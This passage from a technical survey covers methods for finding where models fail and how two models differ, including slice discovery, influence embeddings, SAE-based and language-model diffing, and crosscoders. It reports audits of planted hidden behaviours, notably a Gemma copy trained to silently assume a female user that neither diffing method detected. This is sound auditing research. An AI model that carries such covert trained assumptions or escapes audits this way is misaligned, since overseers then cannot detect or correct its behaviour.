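Eyuboglu and colleagues set *γ* to 10, which gives errors a lot of influence. Suppose a photograph's embedding is 100 times as probable in slice A as in slice B, but the model's prediction has a probability of 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B, and everything else is equal. With *γ* = 1, the factor of 1.8 in favour of B is smaller than the factor of 100 in favour of A, so the photograph goes to A. With *γ* = 10, the factor in favour of B becomes 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, so the photograph goes to B although it looks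 more like the images in A. A user can lower *γ* if the slices seem incoherent and raise it if the model performs well on them.

Many of the 25 slices contain mostly correct predictions. Domino therefore returns the slices whose mix of predicted labels differs most from their mix of correct labels. For example, a slice ranks high if 90% of its photographs have no bird but the model predicts a bird in 80% of them.

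Domino describes a slice by averaging the embeddings of its members, subtracting the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and looking for the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. The phrase gives the auditor a first guess at what the slice contains.

### Domino's results on planted slices

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which they knew one group that the model handled badly. Each case had its own model, trained on photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. They made the groups fail in three ways:

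- In a rare slice, they removed most examples of a subclass from the training data.
- In a correlation slice, they made the right answer go along with some other property, so that the model could rely on that property instead.
- In a noisy-label slice, they gave some examples of a subclass wrong labels.

Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the planted slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of noisy-label slices.

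Some of the misses may not be failures of the method, since a trained model can have weak spots besides the planted one. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated predictions whose errors outside the planted slice were randomly scattered, and the scores were often higher.

A much simpler method did better on correlation slices in photographs. It groups inputs by correct answer and prediction, for example putting every bird that the model missed in one group. These groups are the cells of the confusion matrix, which testers routinely compute. Checking them takes almost no work, so it makes sense to do this before running anything more elaborate.

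On trained image classifiers, using CLIP embeddings instead of the classifier's own activations also raised precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's top ten inputs that belong to the planted slice, by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on chest drains has to represent them somewhere in its activations. An outside embedding can reveal a property that the audited model does not represent, but the audit can then miss properties that the outside model represents poorly.

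### Grouping errors by the training examples behind them

Two errors can look alike but have different causes. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues therefore call a slice coherent if the same training examples affect the model's predictions on all its members (*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, 2023).

An influence function estimates how the loss on a test input *z* would change if developers retrained the model without a training example *z′*. The estimate is ∇L(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*), where each ∇L lists how the loss on that example responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and H describes how the average loss curves around their current values. The estimate is positive if the training example helps the model on the test input and negative if it hurts. To explain a slice, the auditor adds up each training example's influence on all the slice's members and reads the examples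 with the most negative totals, called slice opponents.

A list of influences has one entry for every training example, so it is too long to cluster conveniently. InfEmbed, a method by Wang and colleagues, compresses the list into an influence embedding of about 100 numbers. The dot product of two embeddings gives the influence of one example on the other. InfEmbed then sorts the test inputs into slices by running K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, on their embeddings.

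InfEmbed was run on 5,000 photographs with a classifier that was 69% accurate, and it was set to find slices with at least 25 images and at most 40% accuracy. It returned 25 slices containing 954 images. Examining four typical images and four opponents from each slice means looking at 200 images, which is manageable in an ordinary audit. One slice contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks, which an auditor would be unlikely to group by hand. Its strongest opponents all showed clock hands, which look rather like thin snakes.

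In another test, they added a mark to the training X-rays of one age group so that the model would learn to rely on the mark. InfEmbed found the resulting errors with each of three kinds of mark, and about 80% of the opponents carried the mark. The auditor still has to notice the mark, because the method identifies harmful training examples but not what makes them harmful.

InfEmbed also beat Domino on eight of nine combinations of data type and planted failure. On a separate benchmark of artificial images, it found 91% of the planted weak spots, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, which clusters inputs using a two-dimensional map of the model's activations together with the model's confidence. But InfEmbed's false discovery rate was 15%, about twice PlaneSpot's 7%, so an auditor would spend more time on false leads.

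Influence embeddings tend to separate errors from similar inputs that the model gets right. If the calculation uses only the network's last layer, the similarity of two inputs is the similarity of their activations multiplied by the similarity of their prediction errors. Suppose a news classifier labels two business stories "world" with 90% confidence. Each has an error of +0.9 for "business" and −0.9 for "world", so the similarity of their prediction errors is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. This similarity is only 0.18 between one of these stories and a business story that the model classifies correctly with 90% confidence.

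On a news classifier, InfEmbed returned a slice of 45 business stories that the model had labelled "world". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may give this label to any text that names a country. The slice alone can't confirm this, because it contains no correctly classified stories and so doesn't show how many business stories name a country and still get the right label.

### Coherence as compactness on a manifold

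Researchers often judge a slice's coherence by looking at it or by comparing it with existing labels. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs neither. The measure relies on the common assumption that data such as photographs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Two points on neighbouring folds can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, so straight-line distance can mislead.

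They approximate the surface with a graph that links each input to its *k* nearest neighbours in an embedding. The entry *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if input *j* is among the nearest neighbours of input *i*, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice *S* with |*S*| members is

MC(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ *qᵢⱼ*, summed over all pairs *i*, *j* in *S*

Compactness is the average number of links from a member of a group to its other members. A group of four photographs has a compactness of 3 if each has the other three among its nearest neighbours, and 0 if none is a neighbour of another.

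The MCSD algorithm gives each input a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises Σᵢ *wᵢℓᵢ* + *λ* Σᵢⱼ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*. The first sum rewards high loss, the second rewards compactness, and *λ* balances the two. The weights can add up to at most a fixed fraction of the number of inputs in the dataset. Because MCSD uses only the loss, it also works for tasks other than classification.

Yu and colleagues compared four methods on 886 of the planted-slice cases that Domino's developers had published. The figures are precision-at-10:

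| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weak evidence because it maximises compactness directly. The precision figures are more convincing because they depend on the planted slices. InfEmbed was not in the comparison, so the figures don't show whether MCSD is better than InfEmbed. Domino scored 40% on rare slices in photographs in the tests by Wang and colleagues and 52.5% here, so results from the two papers are not directly comparable.

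The slices look easy to interpret. For a model that detects blond hair, the sample images from MCSD's slice all showed men. The model was right on 34% of the images in that slice, compared with 76% of all images of blond people. For a model that finds pedestrians in driving scenes, the sample images were all taken at night.

### What people concluded from the slices

An easily described slice is useful only if the model does perform worse on inputs that match the description. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience. The model detected objects in everyday photographs. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 slices, four for each of five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, the researchers made 20 more groups of randomly chosen misclassified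 images.

Each participant saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source each group came from. For each group, they looked at the top 20 images, with the model's errors marked, and wrote one description of where the model underperforms. They also selected the images that matched their description and rated how hard it was to write. Three people saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses.

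The researchers then searched the photographs for up to 40 that matched each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They dropped 44 hypotheses because they couldn't find the required 15 matching photographs for each, leaving 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
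|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The correctness of participants' hypotheses differed statistically significantly only between Domino's slices and random errors. Participants found slices from both Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the images. PlaneSpot's slices were as coherent as Domino's by this measure, but about half of the hypotheses based on them were wrong.

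Coherence did not help identify the correct hypotheses within the two algorithms' slices either. The number of matching images had a correlation of only 0.06 with correctness. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

Johnson and colleagues think the cause lies in what the algorithms optimise. An algorithm that looks for errors can pick out the failures within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose the model detects 70% of all giraffes and the same share of giraffes behind a fence (140 of 200), so fences make no difference. The 60 fenced giraffes it misses look alike, and a slice might contain 18 of them and two that it detected. Anyone who saw those 20 images would wrongly conclude that the model fails on fenced giraffes.

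People also interpreted the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. They gave three different descriptions for 30% of the slices.

The study was small, and its participants were students looking at ordinary photographs, so experts in a specialised field might do better or worse. But unlike the tests on planted slices, the study measured whether people reached true conclusions. Its results are a good reason for an auditor to check every hypothesis on other inputs before acting on it.

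### Proposed remedies

Several participants asked to see more images than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve others to check a description. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that let people do this while they are still forming a hypothesis, and that search for counter-evidence, meaning inputs that fit the description but that the model gets right. In the giraffe example, 20 fenced giraffes drawn at random would include about 14 successes, which would immediately refute the hypothesis. Algorithms could also return a representative sample of each group instead of its worst cases. The study did not test any of these ideas, but searching for counter-evidence seems the most promising because the slices leave out the inputs that the model gets right.

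A person can also guide the grouping itself. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few examples of a group, or slice, and trains a small classifier to recognise it. The method repeatedly selects an input whose classification is uncertain, and a person confirms whether it belongs to the slice. On a collection of online comments, the best version recognised one slice with 85.8% accuracy after 250 of 12,504 possible labels. Slices about groups such as women or Christians needed only a few hundred labels, but accuracy on others, such as comments that readers marked as sad, hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. People had already defined these slices, so the experiment shows how to complete a known slice with fewer labels but not how to notice a new one.

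Another weakness is that descriptions of slices often come from an outside model that has no access to how the audited model reached its answers. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for concept bottleneck models, which first predict named properties, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the answer from those properties alone. CB-SLICE changes one property at a time to see which most affect the wrong answers, and groups the errors by the model's confidence in those properties. It also ranks the slices for reading, placing them higher if they are compact and their members receive the same wrong answer.

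This ties each description to the model's own computation, but it works only for networks with this design. CB-SLICE also clusters only errors, so its slices contain no successes. An auditor would still have to check how often the model succeeds on other inputs with the same properties.

### Pools without labels

All these methods depend on labelled data. *GH-ESD* (2025), which extends slice discovery to tasks such as object detection, notes that statistics may not reveal a failure that has too few labelled examples. Unlabelled inputs are far more plentiful, but the auditor can't tell which ones the model gets wrong without labelling them.

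One option is to learn the slices on labelled data and apply them to unlabelled data. Hua, Jin and colleagues, in *Discover, Explain, Improve* (2023), do this for text with a mixture model similar to Domino. Their program assigns each unlabelled sentence to the slice that fits best overall, taking every possible correct label into account. If that slice had a high error rate on labelled data, the program flags the sentence as a probable error. This can find more examples of a known failure, but it will miss kinds of failure that are absent from the labelled data.

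Another option is to rank inputs by the model's uncertainty. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, calculate a score from the probabilities *p₁*, …, *p_N* that a classifier gives to its *N* classes:

1 − Σᵢ *pᵢ*²

The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities would differ. A 50/50 prediction scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50, and a 90/10 prediction scores 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The auditor runs the model on the whole pool and examines the highest-scoring inputs first. Feng and colleagues found that this put misclassified images close to the front of the list, nearly as well as a perfect ordering would. Computing the score requires neither true labels nor access to the network's internals.

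### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure which lines of a program their tests have run, on the theory that a fault in a line that never runs will go unnoticed. *DeepXplore* (2017) applied the same idea to neural networks by measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. An auditor could use this measure to favour inputs that activate neurons earlier inputs did not.

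Later versions of neuron coverage are more detailed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a metric that splits the range of each neuron's activations on the training data into *k* sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another metric counts the neurons whose activations go outside that range, and a third counts the neurons that are ever among the *k* most active in their layer.

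These measures are poor at ranking inputs. Feng and colleagues note that any single input has exactly *k* neurons among the top *k* of each layer, so every input gets the same score. If the auditor instead keeps adding whichever input covers the most new neurons, about 1% of the inputs reach the maximum coverage and the measure can't rank the rest. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that higher test-set coverage does not reliably indicate a more robust network.

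A more basic objection is that an active neuron doesn't show whether the network's answer is right. Also, BERT's neuron 221 responded to song titles, historical dates and objects in pockets, so one question about a song would cover that neuron and leave its other patterns unexamined.

### Confident errors

Uncertainty ranking misses a different kind of failure, the confident error. The score depends only on the model's probabilities, so a wrong answer with 99% confidence gets the same 0.02 as a right answer with 99% confidence, and both end up at the bottom of the list.

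Suppose a model is uncertain about 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs in a pool and gets 400 of them wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 90 wrong. An auditor who reads the 300 most uncertain inputs will find about 120 errors, but none of the 90 confident ones. Those 90 may matter more in an audit, because a model that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as a chest drain in an X-ray, is likely to be confident even when the cue points to the wrong answer.

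Researchers call a model's confident errors "unknown unknowns" because the model's output gives no sign of them. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues propose a method of searching for them. The method first groups similar inputs on which the model is confident, then picks inputs for a person to check and uses the answers to decide which group to draw from next. It mostly returns to groups that have already produced errors, but it continues to try the others in case their error rates are higher.

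For example, suppose a classifier trained on black dogs and on white or brown cats confidently labels many white dogs "cat". Its confident predictions fall into ten groups of equal size. In the group of white dogs, 30% of the predictions are wrong, and the other nine groups have no errors. Across all ten groups, 3% are wrong, so an auditor who reads 100 inputs at random will find about three errors. An auditor who reads five from each group has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one error among the white dogs. If the auditor then takes the remaining 50 inputs from that group, they will find about 15 more errors.

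The advantage depends on how the inputs are grouped. If the embedding sorts animals by pose and not by colour, white dogs will be spread across all ten groups, each group will have about 3% errors, and the guided search will do no better than picking inputs at random. A person must also be able to recognise each wrong answer, which is easy for dogs and cats but much harder for a language model's legal or medical advice.

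## Inputs on which two models or two datasets differ

Auditors can compare two models even when they don't have the right answers. If two image classifiers give different labels to a photograph of a single object, at least one of them is wrong, and a program can find such photographs before anyone labels them. Software engineers use the same method, called differential testing, when they run two programs on the same input and investigate any difference in the outputs.

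A chatbot prompt usually has no single right answer, but comparing two models' replies still helps because it cancels out what the models have in common. Suppose the old version of a model flatters users in 5% of its replies and the new version in 30%. The gap suggests that something changed in training, whether or not the developers intended it. Researchers call the automatic search for systematic differences between two models "model diffing".

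Searching for inputs on which two models disagree cannot reveal a fault that both share. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) mentions a collection of 7,500 difficult photographs on which two well-known classifiers gave the same wrong label 3,149 times.

### The images on which two classifiers disagree most

The method that Wang and colleagues propose is the maximum discrepancy competition. For each pair of classifiers, it works as follows:

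1. Run both classifiers on a large pool of unlabelled images.
2. Drop every image on which either classifier is less than 80% confident.
3. Measure how far apart the two predicted labels are in meaning.
4. Keep the 30 images with the largest distance, with a limit of three for any one predicted label.
5. Ask people two yes-or-no questions about each image: does it contain what the first classifier named, and does it contain what the second one named?

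The distance between two labels comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. The program adds up the weights of the links on the shortest path between the labels, and links near the top of the tree weigh more. Two species of water bird are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart. If the program only checked whether the labels matched, confusing two breeds of dog would count as much as confusing a dog with a watermelon.

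One study ran eleven classifiers on 168,000 photographs from Flickr. Eleven classifiers make 55 pairs, and people had to label 30 images for each pair, for a total of 1,650 images, or about 1% of the pool. With a pool of 100 million, people would still label 1,650 images, and only the computation would increase.

Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the selected images, both were wrong on 13.6%, and both were right on the other 32.9%. Both can be right when a photograph shows two objects, such as guacamole in a mortar. At least one classifier therefore made a confident error on about two thirds of the selected images, and uncertainty ranking puts such errors at the bottom of the list. Some of these errors showed what the classifiers relied on, such as an underwater scene to predict a snorkel or a basketball court to predict a basketball.

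The competition ranks the models but does not give their error rates, because the images are deliberately chosen to be extreme. It also assumes that the models are reasonably good, because two bad classifiers would disagree on images throughout the pool, and their disagreements would reveal much less.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tried a similar idea on text. They took replies from one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran them through that version and another, and gave each token the score

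KL / (*H*₁ + *H*₂)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ. The entropies *H*₁ and *H*₂ measure how uncertain each model's prediction is. The score is highest where both models make confident predictions that disagree. Most of the top-scoring tokens concerned formatting, such as whether a formula opened with one dollar sign or two. The tokens with the sharpest disagreement were a poor guide to differences in behaviour, so most methods for text look for properties that recur across many replies.

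### Comparing documents by their SAE features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to label the properties of each reply:

1. Run every document through a "reader" model and record which SAE features are active at each token. The reader was Llama 3.3 70B, whichever model had written the documents.
2. For each feature, take the highest activation over all tokens. This gives an embedding of 65,536 numbers, most of which come with a description in words.
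3. Binarise the embedding, so that each number becomes 1 if the feature is active in the document and 0 if it is not.
4. Calculate the share of documents in each set that have the feature, and subtract one share from the other.
5. Take up to 200 features with the largest differences and have a language model rewrite their descriptions, using ten documents that activate each feature and ten that don't.
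6. Have a language model summarise these features as at most ten hypotheses, and have a judge model check each hypothesis against every reply.

Because the reader only needs text, the method also works on models whose internals the auditor cannot access.

To compare one model with several others, the program takes the share of that model's replies in which a feature is active and subtracts the highest share among the other models. A feature therefore scores high only if it is much more common in that model's replies than in any other model's. Suppose a feature for asking the user for details is active in 46% of model A's replies, 15% of B's and 40% of C's. The difference is 31 percentage points if the auditor compares A with B alone, but only 6 points if C is included.

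Jiang and colleagues first tested the SAE method on differences they already knew. One test compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from other genres. The other compared a model's replies with versions rewritten in a different tone, such as "casual". GPT-5 compared the top five features with the true difference and gave 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for anything else. The average was 0.75 for films and 0.80 for tones. When they gave GPT-5 both sets of documents and asked for the main difference, its answers scored 0.90 for films and 0.78 for tones. The SAE method can recover known differences, but so can asking a strong language model directly, at least when the difference is large.

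They then compared replies from Grok-4 with replies from nine other leading 2025 models to 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 stood out for clarifying ambiguities and inviting the user to continue. It asked for more details 46 percentage points more often than the next-highest model. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton, then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the description included no basket, answered for several readings and asked for more context.

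Jiang and colleagues also had a language model list the differences between replies and then either summarise or cluster them. The clustering version found Grok-4's invitations too, with a nearly identical gap of 46 points. But both versions used more tokens:

| Comparison | SAE method | Language model, summarising | Language model, clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against several | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
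| A fine-tuned model against its base | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| One model with and without an added instruction | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The SAE method used between an eighth and a half as many tokens as the language model. It saves the most when several models are compared, because it processes each reply once and reuses the result in every comparison, whereas the language model has to reread the replies each time.

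The fine-tuned model in the table was LLaVA-Next, a version of the chatbot Vicuna trained to handle images as well. The SAE method revealed that LLaVA-Next sometimes inserts stray words such as "nobody" into its replies, a behavior no standard test would have covered.

*LatentDiff* (2026) uses SAE features to compare two image collections. For each image, it estimates how much more common the image's features are in one collection than in the other, much as Hodoscope does with its density gap for agent actions. An auditor can then examine the images with the most lopsided ratios.

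### Pairs of properties that occur together

An auditor can also search a single dataset for properties that occur together unexpectedly. This is especially useful for training data, because a model may learn an accidental correlation as if it were a rule.

Jiang and colleagues score each pair of features by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). If *p*(*i*) is the share of documents with feature *i*, and *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share with both *i* and *j*, then

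NPMI(*i*, *j*) = ln[ *p*(*i*, *j*) / (*p*(*i*) *p*(*j*)) ] / −ln *p*(*i*, *j*)

The score is 0 if the features occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they only ever occur together. For example, two features that each appear in 500 of 1,000 documents would share about 250 by chance. If they share 300, the score is ln(0.30/0.25) / −ln 0.30, or 0.15. Two features that appear in the same 10 documents and nowhere else score ln(0.01/0.0001) / −ln 0.01 = 1. The score can therefore pick out a rare link that would barely affect an average. Two features that each appear only once, in the same document, would also score 1, so the search needs a minimum frequency.

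Most high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". To remove these, the program keeps only pairs with a high NPMI whose descriptions have dissimilar embeddings.

Jiang and colleagues planted correlations by adding 10 texts to 990 from a large public corpus. The added texts were Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, or conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method recovered all of these correlations. A language model given the whole collection found them only some of the time, and its answer could change when the researchers shuffled the documents. In a larger test, they gave the language model ten batches of 1,000 texts. When 1% of the texts were planted, it detected the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. At 0.2%, it detected neither in any batch.

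They also searched 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts co-occurred with a "hope" feature in the responses. The matching examples were maths problems whose answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Another model had written those answers, and its formatting instructions asked for the phrase.

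The researchers confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned the habit by writing new prompts that varied the suspected triggers one by one. The model used the phrase most reliably in problems with several parts and a named character, including even some programming questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained from the same base model, never used it. The language model baseline had missed this habit. The phrase is harmless, but the same search could lead an auditor to a harmful link between a kind of prompt and a kind of answer.

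### A language model that lists the differences

The main alternative to SAE features is to have a language model read both replies to each prompt and write down how they differ. Kempf and colleagues built an improved version of this pipeline:

1. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two replies and notes which model shows each property more.
2. The program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, embeds the differences and clusters them.
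3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis.
4. The program attributes the property to whichever model the majority of the differences in the cluster named. It discards the cluster if that majority is below 65%.

The placeholder matters because a language model will generate a difference between any two replies. It puts "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" in the same cluster, which the program drops if the two claims are about equally common.

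The researchers compared this pipeline with the SAE method on three pairs of models. Both methods received replies to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers changed the SAE method so that the reader model also received the prompt, because the meaning of a reply such as "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the user asked "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?".

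They then tested each hypothesis *h* on 500 other prompts. A judge model saw both replies without knowing which model the hypothesis favoured, and decided whether the behaviour was stronger in one reply, stronger in the other, or absent. The verdict *J* is 1 if the judge picked the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picked the other model, and 0 if it picked neither. With *n* prompts,

frequency(*h*) = (number of prompts with *J* ≠ 0) / *n*

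accuracy(*h*) = (number of prompts with *J* = 1) / (number of prompts with *J* ≠ 0)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour appears, and accuracy measures how reliably it identifies the right model when it does. Jiang and colleagues had instead used the difference in frequency between the models, which combines both measures. In terms of the judge's verdicts, this difference is frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

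The distinction mattered for the first pair, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The language model pipeline produced the hypothesis that the copy "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The behaviour appeared on 17 of the 500 prompts, a frequency of 3.4%, and the judge picked the copy every time, an accuracy of 100%. (With 17 cases, the true accuracy could be as low as 84%, at 95% confidence.) The combined score was 0.034. The hypothesis that the copy gives shorter answers had a frequency of 82.6% and an accuracy of 94.2%, for a combined score of 0.73. An auditor who sorted by combined score would read about short answers first and might never reach the dangerous advice.

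Overall, the two methods had similar frequency, accuracy and interestingness, which three language models rated from 1 to 5. They differed in how abstract their hypotheses were:

| Models compared | Language model pipeline | SAE method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and its copy | The copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | The copy uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions |
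| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The preview version uses tables to organise information | The preview version uses more pipe and hyphen characters |

A practitioner could act on either description of the tables. A direct count confirmed the finding, with tables in 0.7% of the older version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's. For Qwen, the SAE method's sentence about connecting words would be harder to use, but another of the method's hypotheses described potentially harmful advice more plainly and applied to 17.2% of prompts.

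Only the language model pipeline detected that the copy's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496. This points to a weakness in the binarised embedding, because a reply seven times as long has many more chances to activate any given feature. Some differences in feature frequency may therefore reflect length alone.

### The assumption that neither method found

The third pair was Gemma 2 9B and a copy that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods reported that the copy gave shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive answers. These differences were real side effects of the training, but neither method found the assumption itself.

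The training had worked, since the copy did assume a female user when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?" Kempf and colleagues therefore checked the prompts with a language model, which classified only 57 of the 1,000 as likely to bring out an assumption about gender. They drew 200 replies from each model for each of the 57, and fewer than 7% assumed a female user, which is about four replies in a run of 1,000 prompts. The original model made the assumption about as often as the copy, so there was no difference in the text to find. A search with 513 better-suited prompts, drawn from nearly 20,000, gave the same result.

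The judge was also unreliable. One reply about packing for Morocco recommended modest dress, "especially for women", and the judge decided that it assumed a female user. Another reply used the same phrase, and the judge called it neutral.

An auditor who compares two models on a general collection of prompts finds only the differences those prompts happen to bring out. The auditor could write prompts on which gender, for example, would matter, but only after suspecting that it does. Another option is to use methods that amplify the difference between the two models.

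Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, provide figures on how much the prompts matter. Their program divides prompts into groups by topic and has a language model write one hypothesis per group about how two models differ. It keeps only the hypotheses that pass a statistical test on other prompts. The table shows how many groups led to a confirmed difference, averaged over several runs:

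| Change to the model | Prompts about personality and values | Prompts designed to bring out stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 (80%) | 25 of 50 (51%) |
| Editing of stored facts | 41 of 135 (30%) | 37 of 50 (75%) |

The personality prompts worked better for the first change and the stereotype prompts for the second. An auditor could hardly have known this in advance, so it seems sensible to use several unrelated collections of prompts.

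In every run, the same program recovered the planted persona from prompts about other topics, although only 65% of those topics revealed it. But Pope and colleagues planted each persona with an instruction that accompanied every prompt. Such an instruction probably affects far more replies than a trained assumption that the model does not state.

### Two verdicts on SAE methods

Jiang and colleagues conclude that SAE embeddings find bigger differences than a language model does, and at lower cost. Kempf and colleagues conclude that a simple language model pipeline does about as well. The two papers share an author, Neel Nanda, and use the same reader model and SAE, so SAE quality doesn't explain the disagreement.

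| | Jiang and colleagues | Kempf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | One model against nine others, and pairs | Pairs only |
| Main measure | Difference in frequency, as checked by a judge | Frequency and accuracy on new prompts, interestingness, abstraction |
| Number of hypotheses from the SAE method | At most 10 | 40 |
| Result for SAEs | Bigger differences with fewer tokens | Similar quality, less abstract hypotheses |

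The two studies' results mostly agree. Jiang and colleagues found the clearest advantage for SAEs when they compared one model with many. For pairs, they report that SAE hypotheses passed the judge's check about as often as the language model's and covered a similar or slightly smaller share of what was distinctive about the target. Kempf and colleagues tested only pairs, with a stronger language model pipeline, and found that the two methods performed about equally well, but they did not compare costs.

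An audit usually compares just two models, the current one and either its previous version or its base model. The language model pipeline is the better starting point for this comparison because its hypotheses are easier to understand and it needs no SAE. SAE embeddings are worth the extra work when the auditor has many models to compare, a very large pool, or a reason to look for rare correlations.

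### Crosscoders

A model can represent something internally that does not appear in its replies. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption about female users, but they did not test this.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare activations directly. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain how they work. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one set of features for two models at once. It receives both models' activations on the same text, picks a few active features, and reconstructs each model's activations from them. Every feature *i* therefore has two directions, *dᵢ*ᴬ in model A and *dᵢ*ᴮ in model B. The lengths of these directions show which model uses the feature more:

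*Rᵢ* = ‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ / (‖*dᵢ*ᴬ‖ + ‖*dᵢ*ᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, a value near 1 means that only A does, and a value near 0 means that only B does. The auditor then reads the inputs that most strongly activate the features with values near 0 or 1.

Crosscoder training works against finding differences between the models because it favors shared features. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, while a feature that belongs to one model reduces it only for that model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model and keep them out of the other model's reconstruction.

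The researchers applied this version to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using ordinary web text and chats. One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening this feature made it produce propaganda, and weakening the feature made it answer more truthfully. Comparing replies would have shown the refusal but not that Qwen could answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced reply into an assertion of American superiority.

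Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but not the feature they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These are the best examples from a long list. Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most features reserved for one model do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that many features that seem specific to one model represent concepts both models share, whether the crosscoder reserves features or relies on *R*. Results also vary between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but the American exceptionalism feature in only two.

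Narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model further on one small topic, is a common way to plant behaviours for testing, but crosscoders have particular trouble with it. It changes few activations, and those only slightly, so the change hardly affects the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second training goal: the crosscoder must also predict the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's, using only features outside the shared set. Part of the training text is both models' replies to general prompts, which makes the effects of the fine-tuning more prominent.

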